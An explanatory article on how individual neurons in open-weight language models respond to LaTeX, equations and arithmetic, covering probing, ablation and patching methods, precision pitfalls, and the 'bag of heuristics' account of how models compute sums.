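# Neurons that respond to mathematical notation in language models, and how far a single neuron can be said to have a role

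## What a neuron is and what it would mean for it to have a role

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Most current models are transformers, which pass long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Those layers contain many thousands of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number for every piece of text. A neuron fires when that number is large. Researchers examining neurons one at a time have found some that fire mainly on LaTeX (the markup in which mathematicians and physicists type formulas), on equations, or on sums with a particular operator or answer. This firing pattern alone does not establish whether the neuron has a role in the model, such as recognising equations or helping to add.

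Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose learned numbers (parameters, or weights) anyone can download and alter. These models range from about 70 million to about 70 billion parameters.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the prompt "226 - 68 =" becomes four tokens, one for each number and symbol. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with prompts of this shape. They put the limit for single-token numbers at 1,000 in the Llama 3 models and at 520 in two older ones, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Such a model receives 226 as one symbol and has to learn from its training text that the symbol has a 2 in the hundreds place. Nikankin and colleagues warn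 that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently. The LaTeX command `\frac`, which typesets a fraction, may likewise be one token or several (a backslash and then "frac", for example), depending on the vocabulary, so "the neuron that fires on `\frac`" can mean slightly different things in two models.

The model then looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for each token. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel that all layers communicate through but that does no processing itself. The layers alternate between two types. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, which is how anything about "226" reaches the position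 of "=". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, work on each position separately and hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

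### The neuron as a key and a value

The neurons in question are the hidden units of the MLP layers. Write x for the vector that enters the layer. Neuron number i has two vectors of its own, k_i and v_i, which training has fixed. Its activation is

a_i = σ(x · k_i)

and the layer adds to the residual stream the sum

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + … 

with one term for each neuron. The dot product x · k_i is large when x points in roughly the same direction as k_i. The function σ is a nonlinearity. In the simplest version, ReLU, it keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero; GELU, which many models use, is a smoothed version that dips slightly below zero. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the fuller form, which adds learned constants (biases) inside σ and to the output.

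In a two-dimensional example with ReLU, a neuron has k_i = (1, −1) and v_i = (0, 3). If x = (2, 1), the dot product of k_i and x is 1, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds (0, 3) to the stream. If x = (1, 2), the dot product is −1, so the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. So k_i determines which inputs activate the neuron, and v_i determines the direction it writes into the stream. That direction is the same for every input, and the activation changes only how much of v_i is added.

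Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating the pair as a memory entry, with k_i as the key and v_i as the value. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly drawn neurons, they collected the 25 text prefixes that activated it most and asked graduate students to name any pattern that appeared in at least three of those prefixes. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer fired on text that ended in "substitutes", and another in layer 13 fired on text that ended partway through a time range.

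The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each v_i by the unembedding to find the token it favoured most, then compared that token with the next word in the text that had activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to 3.5% from layer 11, which is small but well above the 0.0004% or so expected by chance.

In the same study, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns among each neuron's 25 strongest examples, so a typical neuron responded to more than one thing. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token differed from that of every individual neuron in it. The key-value reading describes the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't follow that each entry holds a single fact.

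### Gated neurons, and activations below zero

The Llama models use a variant of this layer. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the variant, SwiGLU, is now a standard component of open models including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Each neuron gets a third vector, the gate g_i, and its activation becomes a product:

a_i = σ(x · g_i) × (x · k_i)

Here σ is Swish, another smoothed ReLU. Nikankin and colleagues apply the key-value reading to Llama 3 by treating this product as the neuron's activation and v_i, as before, as the value vector.

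Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have a negative activation, because the second factor can have either sign. When the gate is open and x points away from k_i, the activation is strongly negative and the layer subtracts v_i. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron in OLMo-7B, another open model. If the text calls for a time word and the model is not yet predicting "when", the activation is negative and the neuron makes "when" more likely. If neither "when" nor any other time word is expected, the activation is positive and the neuron makes "when" less likely. They inferred this from the weights and from example texts, without altering the neuron, and they acknowledge that they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable.

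Intervention experiments also provide evidence that values below zero matter, though these values are the inputs to the nonlinearity. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), from researchers at MIT and Red Hat AI, studied models with smooth nonlinearities. It reports that setting only the negative inputs to zero in a small group of neurons sharply lowered scores on two grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the group left grammar largely intact.

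A list of the highest activations of a neuron that supposedly fires on equations may therefore cover only half of its behaviour. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) goes further and splits the gate of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, into several channels, each with its own description. The example texts show positive and negative activations in different colours.

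### Why anyone looks at hidden units

A transformer contains many lists of numbers, and Elhage and colleagues argue that most of the entries need not mean anything by themselves. If we rotate the whole residual stream, so that every vector x becomes Rx for some rotation R, and rotate every k_i and v_i with it, the dot products don't change, since (Rx) · (Rk_i) equals x · k_i. Every neuron's activation therefore stays the same, and so do the model's predictions if the other matrices that read from or write to the stream are rotated to match. (They set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.) But the seventh coordinate of the stream now holds a different number. Since the model works equally well after any such rotation, there is little reason to expect that coordinate to stand for "inside an equation". This also applies to the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, because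 that output is a vector in the stream.

The argument does not apply to hidden units because σ acts on each of them separately. If two hidden units have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the hidden units changes what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with single coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is part of a formula".

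In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many components Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right verb form after a subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They ranked the components by estimated influence, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average values, and checked how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. It took about 100 times as many MLP output coordinates as hidden units to preserve the same amount of that preference. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. The task is grammatical, so the result applies to mathematics only by analogy, but it does show that it matters a great deal where in the model one measures. Some papers use "neuron" for coordinates of the MLP output or of the residual stream, and their findings are not about hidden units.

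Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary in practice, contrary to what the theory predicts. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each dimension.

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to form hypotheses about MLP neurons, except for some near the start of the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

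### The tools

Two common tools study a model without changing it. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limit their probes to a small number of neurons; when the limit is one, the search finds the neuron that best predicts the property. The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the unembedding, as though the vector came from the end, and reads off the tokens with the highest logits. Applied to v_i, it gives the tokens that the neuron directly promotes, as in the test by Geva and colleagues. The logit lens mainly assumes that every layer represents tokens in the same way as the last layer, which Geva and colleagues call naive. The failure of this assumption may be why they found no agreement in the early layers.

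The other tools change an activation while the model runs. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, to test what the model loses without it. Using zero is simpler, but it may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different prompt. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, stored the activations from "21 + 17 =", put one of them into the run on "226 - 68 =", and measured whether probability moved from 158 towards 38. Steering changes activations to produce a chosen output. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They could change the output by setting a few neurons that carry the intermediate step.

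### Three claims about a neuron that fires on "="

Suppose someone finds a neuron in Llama 3 8B that fires on the equals sign. This could support three different claims.

The weakest claim about a neuron's role is that it is selective for "=", meaning that it fires more strongly on that token than on others. Anyone can check this by running text through the model and recording the neuron's activations.

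A second claim is that the sign can be decoded from the neuron, meaning that a probe given only the neuron's activation can detect whether the current token is "=". A neuron can strongly prefer "=" and still be a poor basis for decoding it, because the token is rare. Suppose one token in a thousand is an equals sign, and the neuron fires on 90% of equals signs and 1% of everything else, a ninety-fold preference. In 100,000 tokens, the 100 equals signs produce 90 firings and the 99,900 other tokens produce 999, so only about one firing in twelve is on "=". A probe on this neuron would have high recall (it catches most equals signs) but very low precision (most of the tokens it flags are not equals signs). A probe can also decode "=" almost perfectly from several neurons together, even when none of them is strongly selective for it.

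The third claim is that the neuron has a functional role, meaning that its activation changes what the model goes on to compute and output. Neither of the other two claims implies this. Later layers may not use the direction v_i, or another neuron may cancel it. The neuron may also affect the output in a way that has little to do with the sign. In prompts such as "226 - 68 =", the equals sign is the last token, so the model has to produce its answer at that position. A neuron that helps to produce 158 therefore has to be active on "=", and so does a neuron that only signals that some number comes next. Both look like equals-sign neurons if we only record when they fire on such prompts.

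Gurnee and colleagues argue that a probe with very few neurons is a more reliable sign of use than a large one, because it has too little capacity to memorise accidental correlations. That is a reason to treat its neurons as candidates, but to show that the model uses them, someone has to change their activation and find that the output changes in the way the proposed role predicts. For instance, the model's answers to sums might get worse while its ordinary prose does not. Researchers have measured selectivity and decodability well for many mathematical neurons, but whether the model uses those neurons is disputed.

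## Neurons that respond to LaTeX, equations and other formatting

The founding study of neurons that respond to mathematical notation is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Gurnee and colleagues searched seven models from EleutherAI's open-weight Pythia family for neurons that match any of more than 100 features. The models range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Most of the features, such as parts of speech and programming languages, were unrelated to mathematics, but one set came from the LaTeX source of arXiv papers.

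### The LaTeX features

Gurnee and colleagues name twelve LaTeX features, though they count 14 in their summary. Four indicate whether a token is part of a paper's title, author list, abstract or references. The other eight indicate whether a token is in mathematics of any kind, a formula within a line of text, a formula on its own line, a fraction, a numerator, a denominator, a subscript or a superscript.

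To label the tokens, the researchers took the first 1,024 tokens of every arXiv document of at least that length in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained the models. This gave them 4,486 extracts, or about 4.6 million tokens. They used search patterns to identify most of the text features and a simple parser for the mathematics. A token counted as part of a structure only if it lay between the marks that define it. In `x_{ij}`, for example, "ij" is in the subscript but the opening `_{` is not. A neuron that fires only on the mark that opens a formula would score poorly on these labels, even though it responds to LaTeX. One online post, *tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small lm*, proposes a detector for the LaTeX dollar sign, but this is a learned feature (a unit of a second network that re-expresses the activations), not a neuron.

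Detecting that a token is inside a formula is harder than detecting a dollar sign. The token "a" can be a variable or an English article, and a dollar sign can open or close an inline formula, so this requires information from earlier tokens, which only attention layers can supply. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of each layer run in parallel, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the first layer's neurons therefore depend only on the current token. These neurons cannot distinguish the variable from the article.

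### How sparse probing works

To find a neuron that responds to numerators, Gurnee and colleagues sampled tokens that lie in numerators (positive examples) and tokens that don't (negative examples). They drew half of the negatives from denominators and half at random. Across the LaTeX data, about 26% of the examples were positive. They then ran the model on the extracts and recorded the activation of every neuron in a layer at each sampled token.

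A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use no more than k of these neurons. It adds up their activations with learned weights,

w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_k a_k + b

and predicts "numerator" if the total is positive. When k is 1, this amounts to a threshold on one neuron's activation.

The hard part is choosing the neurons. A layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 of them, which make 134 million possible pairs and more than 700 billion triples. The simplest shortcut gives neuron j the score

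s_j = (mean activation of j on positive examples) − (mean activation of j on negative examples)

and keeps the k neurons with the highest scores. A more expensive method looks for the best possible set with a mathematical guarantee, though it often ran into the one-minute time limit that the researchers had set. Whichever method picks the neurons, the next step is to fit the weights again on those neurons alone and test the probe on tokens that the researchers have held back. They repeat all this for every layer, since most features show up clearly only in some layers.

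The main measure of success was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when the probe catches most tokens with the feature (recall) and most of the tokens it flags have it (precision). The best single neuron reached an F1 of 0.83, averaged over all models and features with the best layer for each, against 0.57 for a random neuron. The best set of eight neurons reached 0.91. With one neuron, the simple difference of means did as well as the guaranteed search and took 0.3 seconds instead of 53. These averages mix LaTeX with grammar, programming languages and facts about people, so they don't measure how well one neuron picks out a fraction or a subscript.

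A probe's score also depends on the choice of negative examples. If a neuron that fires on all mathematics is tested as a numerator detector on 26 numerators, 37 denominators and 37 random tokens, it fires on every numerator and denominator, so its precision is at most 26 out of 63, or 41%. If random tokens replace the denominators, and one random token in ten is mathematical, the neuron fires on only about 7 of the 74 negatives. Its precision rises to 78%, which makes the same neuron look much more like a numerator neuron.

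Gurnee and colleagues treat high recall with low precision as a hint that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, and high precision with low recall as a hint that it responds to something narrower. When they probed Pythia 6.9B for passive verbs, they found neuron 8915 of layer 8, which fires on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions. When they probed for verbs in general, they found a neuron in the next layer that fires on most verbs but not on passive ones. There is no reason to expect a model to divide mathematical text by LaTeX's categories any more closely than it follows these grammatical ones.

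### Context neurons as a comparison

The clearest examples in the study are neurons that respond to a whole kind of text, such as French, the programming language Go or US patent documents. Gurnee and colleagues call them context neurons and found them mostly in the middle layers. To locate them, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed those averages. They then recorded the activation at every token to check that a French neuron, for example, did not respond only to French nouns. The Go neuron, in Pythia 1B, fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. These neurons look much more selective than the ones the same researchers found for two-word phrases such as "prime factors", which also fire on many unrelated phrases.

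The kinds of text they probed for included arXiv papers. The LaTeX probes take both their positive and negative examples from arXiv papers, so a neuron that fires throughout a paper doesn't help to separate the two sets. Anyone who compared scientific papers with novels instead could easily mistake a neuron that responds to arXiv papers in general for a LaTeX neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated context neurons, setting one neuron to zero on every token and measuring the change in the model's loss. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that comes next. It rose on the matching kind of text and hardly changed on other kinds. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The two figures may not be directly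 comparable, because the study's examples of language neurons come from the smallest model and its examples of neurons for sources such as patents come from the largest. But one would expect a smaller effect in a model with more than 40 times as many neurons, some of which may do similar work.

A good probe score does not guarantee an effect like this. Gurnee and colleagues also found single neurons that predicted a named person's gender or occupation, but ablating them one at a time barely affected the model's ability to classify people. They suggest that the model had already retrieved the fact in an earlier layer, or that other neurons compensated. They report no ablation of the LaTeX neurons, so although some neurons in Pythia distinguish parts of a LaTeX document, we don't know whether the model's predictions depend on them.

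Even the context neurons are hard to describe exactly. Many of the code neurons don't fire on code comments, and the French neuron fires on French names in English text. A neuron for equations would raise similar problems, since it isn't obvious whether the word "if" inside a displayed formula should count as mathematics. Gurnee and colleagues think that the context neurons probably respond to one feature each, but they stress how hard this is to prove. A neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size.

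A larger model can have separate neurons for cases that a smaller one handles with a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of words in capital letters. A small model may have one neuron for all of them, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Similarly, a search for a single "mathematics" neuron might succeed in a small model but fail in a large one that has neurons for several kinds of mathematics.

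### The title neuron

The LaTeX neuron that Gurnee and colleagues discuss in most detail responds to the titles of papers. A probe using only this neuron reached an F1 score above 0.95, so it caught nearly all the title tokens in the test data and raised few false alarms. But when the researchers looked at the raw number of activations instead of the proportions, paper titles accounted for less than half of them. They inspected the rest and found that the neuron was also firing on section titles.

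Both results can be true because section headings are rare. Suppose a paper of 10,000 tokens has 15 tokens in its title and 20 in its section headings, and the neuron fires on all 35 and on nothing else. The paper's title then accounts for 43% of the activations. A test set drawn from many such papers, with 1,000 title tokens and 3,000 random tokens from outside the titles, would include only about six tokens from section headings. The probe would flag about 1,006 tokens, of which 1,000 are title tokens, so its precision would be 99.4%.

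So the score was accurate, but "paper title" was too narrow a description. If the researchers had suspected that the neuron responded to headings of every kind, they could have included many section headings among the negatives, and the precision would have dropped. Random negatives include very few examples of any rare kind of text, including the kinds most likely to produce false positives.

### Why a good test score can mean poor precision on real text

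When the text a neuron responds to is rare, most of its activations can be false alarms, even if these are scattered, as in the earlier equals sign example, rather than sharing a feature, as the title neuron's did. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 tokens of ordinary text belongs to an equation, and that a neuron fires on 95% of equation tokens and 0.1% of all others. In a million tokens, it fires on 475 equation tokens and about 1,000 others, so only 32% of its activations are on equations. If we instead test it on 500,000 tokens of each kind, it fires on 475,000 equation tokens and 500 others, so 99.9% of its activations are on equations.

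In general, if a share p of the tokens belongs to equations, the neuron fires on a share r of those (its recall), and it fires on a share f of the rest, then

precision = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

Every row of the table uses r = 0.95 and f = 0.001. The middle row has the same share of positive examples as the LaTeX probing data.

| Share of tokens in equations | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 99.9% | 0.97 |
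| 26% | 99.7% | 0.97 |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 32% | 0.48 |

In the last row, the neuron would reach 90% precision only if it fired on at most about one in 19,000 of the other tokens. A probing test can hardly measure a rate that low. With 3,000 negative examples, a neuron that fires on one in 1,000 of the other tokens would produce about three false alarms, and one that fires on at most one in 19,000 would usually produce none.

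A probe's high F1 score is therefore good evidence that a neuron is selective, but a poor guide to what most of its activations in ordinary text are about. Finding that out requires running the model on a lot of ordinary text and looking at the tokens that activate the neuron. If the false alarms are scattered, "equations, with some noise" may be a fair description. If most of them are prices or lines of code, a different description is needed. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar for neurons that seemed to recognise athletes in particular sports. They calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of the neurons responded to the sport in general, while the "ice hockey player" neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.

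### Punctuation and digits

A neuron's value vector can also help correct a description of the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. Applying the logit lens to the value vectors, they saw that these neurons raise the scores of most tokens with a capital letter and lower those of most tokens without one, as one would expect before a new sentence. But the lowercase tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help predict web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

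The 2023 study's lists of interpretable neurons, in wesg52's *sparse-probing* repository, refer to the first release of the Pythia models. EleutherAI has since updated those models. A label such as "neuron 3108 of layer 6" identifies a neuron only in one set of weights, so anyone who looks up the same number in the current models may find a neuron that does something else. This raises the question of whether a second training run would produce an equivalent neuron anywhere in the model.

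In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 medium, an open model of about 400 million parameters, that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they looked for the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, the best match will show some correlation by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer and subtracted the resulting correlation. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other four versions, exceeded 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary.

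Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) and higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart in a model that differs only in its seed, so a description of one neuron usually applies only to the model it was found in.

Several of the neurons that do recur track punctuation or digits. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The most common type fires on a single word or part of a word, often with several near-duplicates in the same model. This is a little surprising, because a token's embedding already identifies it. In the 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues gave this as the reason they found no dedicated neurons for prefixes and suffixes. The later result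 makes a neuron for a token such as `\frac` more plausible, but it also suggests that there could be several, so ablating one might have little effect.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also sorted neurons by their value vectors. One neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and others promote or suppress single digits. A neuron that makes years less likely fires much more often when the next token is a year. The researchers think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many promoting and suppressing neurons into a better estimate. Someone who recorded only the activations would probably conclude that this neuron helps to predict years, which is the opposite of its direct effect.

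*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using a smaller sample of 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero hardly changed them. The second result is hard to believe without replication, because it would mean that about 94% of the neurons contribute almost nothing.

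Neither study of universality describes a neuron for LaTeX or for equations, but this is only weak evidence that no such neuron recurs. Nandan and colleagues didn't sort their neurons by what activates them. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues sorted theirs mainly by properties of single tokens, grammatical labels and the source of the document, none of which shows whether a token is inside a formula. The GPT-2 versions were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that probably contains far less LaTeX than EleutherAI's Pile, which includes arXiv papers. According to the published version of the 2024 study, the correlations leave out line breaks, so the search could also have missed neurons that respond mainly to those. A better test would apply the LaTeX labels from the 2023 study to several models that were trained on arXiv papers and differ only in their seeds.

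## Neurons that help compute arithmetic answers

Arithmetic suits intervention experiments better than LaTeX does, because a sum has one right answer and researchers can check whether changing a neuron changes the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues did this for a very large number of neurons, and their study makes the best-known case that single neurons have arithmetic roles. They argue that a model answers "226 - 68 =" using many neurons that each fire on a simple pattern in the numbers and make answers that fit the pattern a little more likely, rather than through anything like written subtraction. They call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

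### Models and prompts

The four models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6B). None had extra training on arithmetic. Every prompt had the form "226 - 68 =". The operands ran from 0 to 300, and the answer had to be a single token, which rules out negative results. Division rounded down, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts to find the important components and another 100 to test them. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

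Llama 3 8B answers about 95% of such prompts correctly, and the 70B model, which is weakest at division, answers 88% correctly. The two older models do much worse on addition and subtraction: Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. They do better on division, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0. For these older models, the study therefore describes how they solve the minority of sums they get right. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3 8B.

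### The indirect-effect score

To find out which components matter, the researchers patched activations from one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", into the run on another, such as "226 - 68 =". Write r for the right answer, 158, and r′ for the answer to the other prompt, 38. If P is a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it, the component's score is

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

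The first fraction is the relative increase in the probability of 38, and the second grows as 158 loses probability. If a patch doubles the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002 and halves that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, both fractions equal 1, so the score is 1. The researchers average the score over many prompts.

Because the score measures relative changes, it can be large even when the model's answer is very unlikely to change. If the probability of 38 rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 and that of 158 stays the same, the first fraction is 9 and the score is 4.5. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement with logits instead of probabilities and the same components ranked highest, so using relative changes doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking much.

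The score comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, who applied it mainly to whole layers. A layer might score highly because it carries the operands or because it carries the result. As a control, they repeated the patching with pairs of questions that share an answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, where patching should still have an effect if the layer carries the operands but not if it carries the result. In GPT-J, the MLP layers in the second half of the model, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed, and 4.4% when they matched. The share was 8.7% on questions that only required repeating a number from the prompt, so these layers do more than produce numbers.

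Stolfo and colleagues also scored individual coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which they call neurons although they are not hidden units. In layer 19 of GPT-J, they compared the 400 coordinates that mattered most for arithmetic with the 400 that mattered most for repeating a number. About 22% were in both groups, compared with 9.8% for two random selections.

### From layers to neurons

In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that the MLP layers affected the answer more than the attention layers did. The numbers first pass through the first MLP layer, where one neuron fires on numbers near 17 or 170, another on numbers above 100, and a third on numbers that end in 8. Attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) then copy information to the position of the equals sign. The same three heads do this for all four operators, with one copying the first operand, one the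 operator and one the second operand. Addition, subtraction and division need three further heads each, but multiplication needs 17.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the answer from the residual stream at every layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Attention heads matter little that late in the model, so the MLP layers in its second half presumably add the answer to the residual stream.

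To check that they had found the right components, the researchers replaced all the others with their average activations and calculated the faithfulness of what was left:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

Here NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. M is the whole model, c is the set of components kept, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the kept components do as well as the whole model. Faithfulness ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

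NL is used as a proxy for accuracy, but it can be high even when the model gets the sum wrong. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, NL is 0.95. High faithfulness therefore means only that the correct answer's logit is close to the highest.

Next they patched the neurons in the later MLP layers one at a time, at the equals sign. Only a few in each layer had a large effect. They then ranked the neurons in each layer. Keeping the top 200, about 1.5% of the layer, and replacing the rest with averages was enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, this gives 3,200 neurons for each operator. These neurons don't do arithmetic by themselves, since the test left the earlier MLP layers and the important attention heads in place.

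A much smaller group of neurons may account for most of one layer's contribution to addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the model, by how closely their value vectors line up with directions that encode the result of an addition. With all the other neurons in that layer set to zero, accuracy on addition was 86%, compared with 95% for the intact model. The errors were mostly on larger numbers, which suggests that the 28 are not the complete set. The cutoff for including a neuron was also chosen by eye.

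Which neurons count as important also depends on how importance is measured. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) estimated each neuron's effect on the prediction from gradients, which takes less compute than patching the neuron. This method recovered only 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, but 14 of 15 for questions about weekdays.

### How small increases add up to 158

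Neuron 12439 of layer 24 is one of the 3,200 neurons for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on many subtractions and plotted the neuron's activation at the equals sign against the two operands. The activation was high when the result was between 150 and 180, as it is for 226 − 68. Using the logit lens, they also found that the neuron's value vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

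This neuron can't select 158 by itself, because it also raises the logits of 157 and 171. The proposal is that other neurons fire on the same prompt for other reasons, each raising the logits of its own set of numbers, and that 158 gets the largest total because it belongs to the most sets.

As a simplified example, suppose that one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second does the same for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three conditions. If the numbers from 0 to 999 otherwise have equal logits, 158 is the most likely answer after the softmax, but its probability is only about 1%, because 44 other numbers satisfy two of the conditions and hundreds satisfy one. With five neurons of each kind instead of one, its probability rises to about 76%. A model could therefore give one answer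 a high probability even if each neuron involved only slightly raises the logits of many numbers.

### Types of heuristic

By looking at the plots, Nikankin and colleagues arrived at five types of heuristic. The examples in the table come from Llama 3 8B.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Addition, neuron 9208 of layer 31: results from 240 to 270 |
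| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Multiplication, neuron 9988 of layer 30: numbers divisible by 13 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Addition, neuron 2919 of layer 31: results with 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Subtraction, neuron 8806 of layer 30, which promotes 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Division, neuron 9306 of layer 24: 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

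The ten numbers that the multiplication neuron's value vector promotes most, including 585, 936 and 364, are all multiples of 13. The neuron fires when either operand is divisible by 13, which means the product is also divisible by 13.

The researchers call a heuristic direct if the neuron's firing depends on both operands and its value vector promotes the matching results, as with neuron 12439. In an indirect heuristic, the firing depends on a single operand, and the value vector often supplies information to later layers without promoting likely answers. For example, neuron 10226 of layer 16 fires on additions with small operands, but the three numbers it promotes most, 922, 169 and 322, have no obvious connection to those operands. One would expect more neurons of this kind in the earlier of the 16 layers, because more layers follow that can use the information.

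*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same classification to neurons in Llama 3 8B that matter for addition in three formats: symbols, word problems and Python code. On the symbolic prompts, the most common type was digit patterns in the result (808 neurons), followed by remainders (596) and ranges (387) of the result. Patterns in the operands were rarer. One neuron can count towards several types.

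### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues assigned the labels with a four-step matching procedure rather than by hand. The procedure compares a neuron with a specific heuristic, such as "the result is between 150 and 180".

1. Record the neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of operands.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct answer. The product estimates how much the neuron helps with that prompt.
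3. List the prompts that fit the heuristic, and call their number k. Then list the k prompts with the highest values from the earlier steps.
4. Divide the number of prompts on both lists by k. If the overlap is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

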